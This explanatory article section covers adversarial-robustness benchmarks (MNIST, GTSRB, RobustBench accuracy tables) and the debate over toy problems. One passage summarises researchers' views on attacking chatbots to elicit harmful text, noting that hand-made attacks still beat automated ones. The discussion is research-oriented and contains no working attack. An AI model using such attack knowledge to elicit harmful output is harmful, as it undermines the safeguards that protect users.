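They give a similar argument for norm limits in general. A classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though one that withstands them may fail too. This supports using a simple test to reject defences, but not to approve them.

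### Robust accuracy on photographs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, uses neither MNIST nor GTSRB. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's 186 entries with ordinary networks to measure how much the defences reduce clean accuracy. The last column of the table covers only the 90 entries where he had a figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

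| Dataset and limit | Entries | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the L∞ limit keeps 75.28% accuracy. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% at the same limit against a weaker set of attacks, so defences for photographs have improved a great deal. The newest entries date from 2024, and later networks may do better. For ImageNet, the average of 46.69% is the safest figure to quote, because the Bunzel caption that gives 64% for the best ImageNet entry also gives 64% for the best CIFAR-10 entry, which contradicts his text.

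The small loss of clean accuracy on MNIST is one finding that clearly does not carry over. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network by only 0.4 points. The best CIFAR-10 entry has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

A leaderboard for MNIST digits with the usual limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel would have been less informative, because thresholding pixel values already protects most digits at that limit, and hand edits within it can change what people see.

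### The argument over small benchmarks

Testing an idea on small images takes little computing power and can show that the idea is wrong. Carlini and Wagner needed only digits to show that defensive distillation hid the gradient, and Tjeng and colleagues could calculate a digit network's exact error when doing so was mostly infeasible for networks that classify photographs. Digits are also useful for teaching, because a student can train a network on a laptop, attack it within minutes and see every changed pixel.

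Critics object first that a network can do well on such a dataset for reasons peculiar to it, as the blank border and the thresholds showed. They also object to the kind of attacker that most research assumes. *Ares* (2022), which describes software for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but thought the subject "looks futuristic". It attributes this partly to that assumed attacker. Even the traffic sign attacker is questionable, because few people would have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs, as Carlini and colleagues remark.

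Another complaint is that toy problems have absorbed years of work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that researchers need more toy problems, though they agree that progress has been poor and that resistance to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, carried out many of the experiments on digits described above.

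They worry that the field has moved on to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier has an exact definition of success, and the attacker can follow a gradient. Someone attacking a chatbot may want "harmful" text, which nobody has formally defined, and may type anything. Text consists of separate symbols, so gradients help much less, and people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. Many chatbots also change without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

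Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when they expose a real danger. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow problems with exact definitions, like those that norm limits provided for images. They argue that if researchers cannot solve these problems, there is little hope of solving the broader ones.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that norm limits were always a stand-in for real security, and that researchers may have dropped them because they are now ready to study real attackers directly. Others point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be progress against typical attacks rather than the worst ones, and that current tests cannot settle the matter.

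These are good arguments for defining problems exactly, but weaker ones for using MNIST. Classifying digits at ε = 0.3 is a precisely defined problem, yet a network got most of its robustness by thresholding pixel values. A small benchmark also has to be hard for the same reason as the problem it stands for. By that standard, Ding and colleagues' results suggest that images of clothing are a better benchmark than images of digits, even though both are the same size.

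### MNIST and GTSRB in 2026

Researchers still use both datasets, and how realistic the images need to be depends on the claim. The 2026 verification competition used both to compare verifiers, which doesn't require images that resemble what a car's camera sees, although the verifiers may rank differently on larger networks.

The choice of dataset matters more for the 2026 work on mask-aware training because its claim is about traffic signs themselves. Its certified accuracy on GTSRB applies to images already cropped to the sign, so it does not cover a sticker that stops a car from detecting the sign.

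Kühr and colleagues relied on the dataset less, because they used GTSRB only for training and tested their infrared attack on newly filmed signs.
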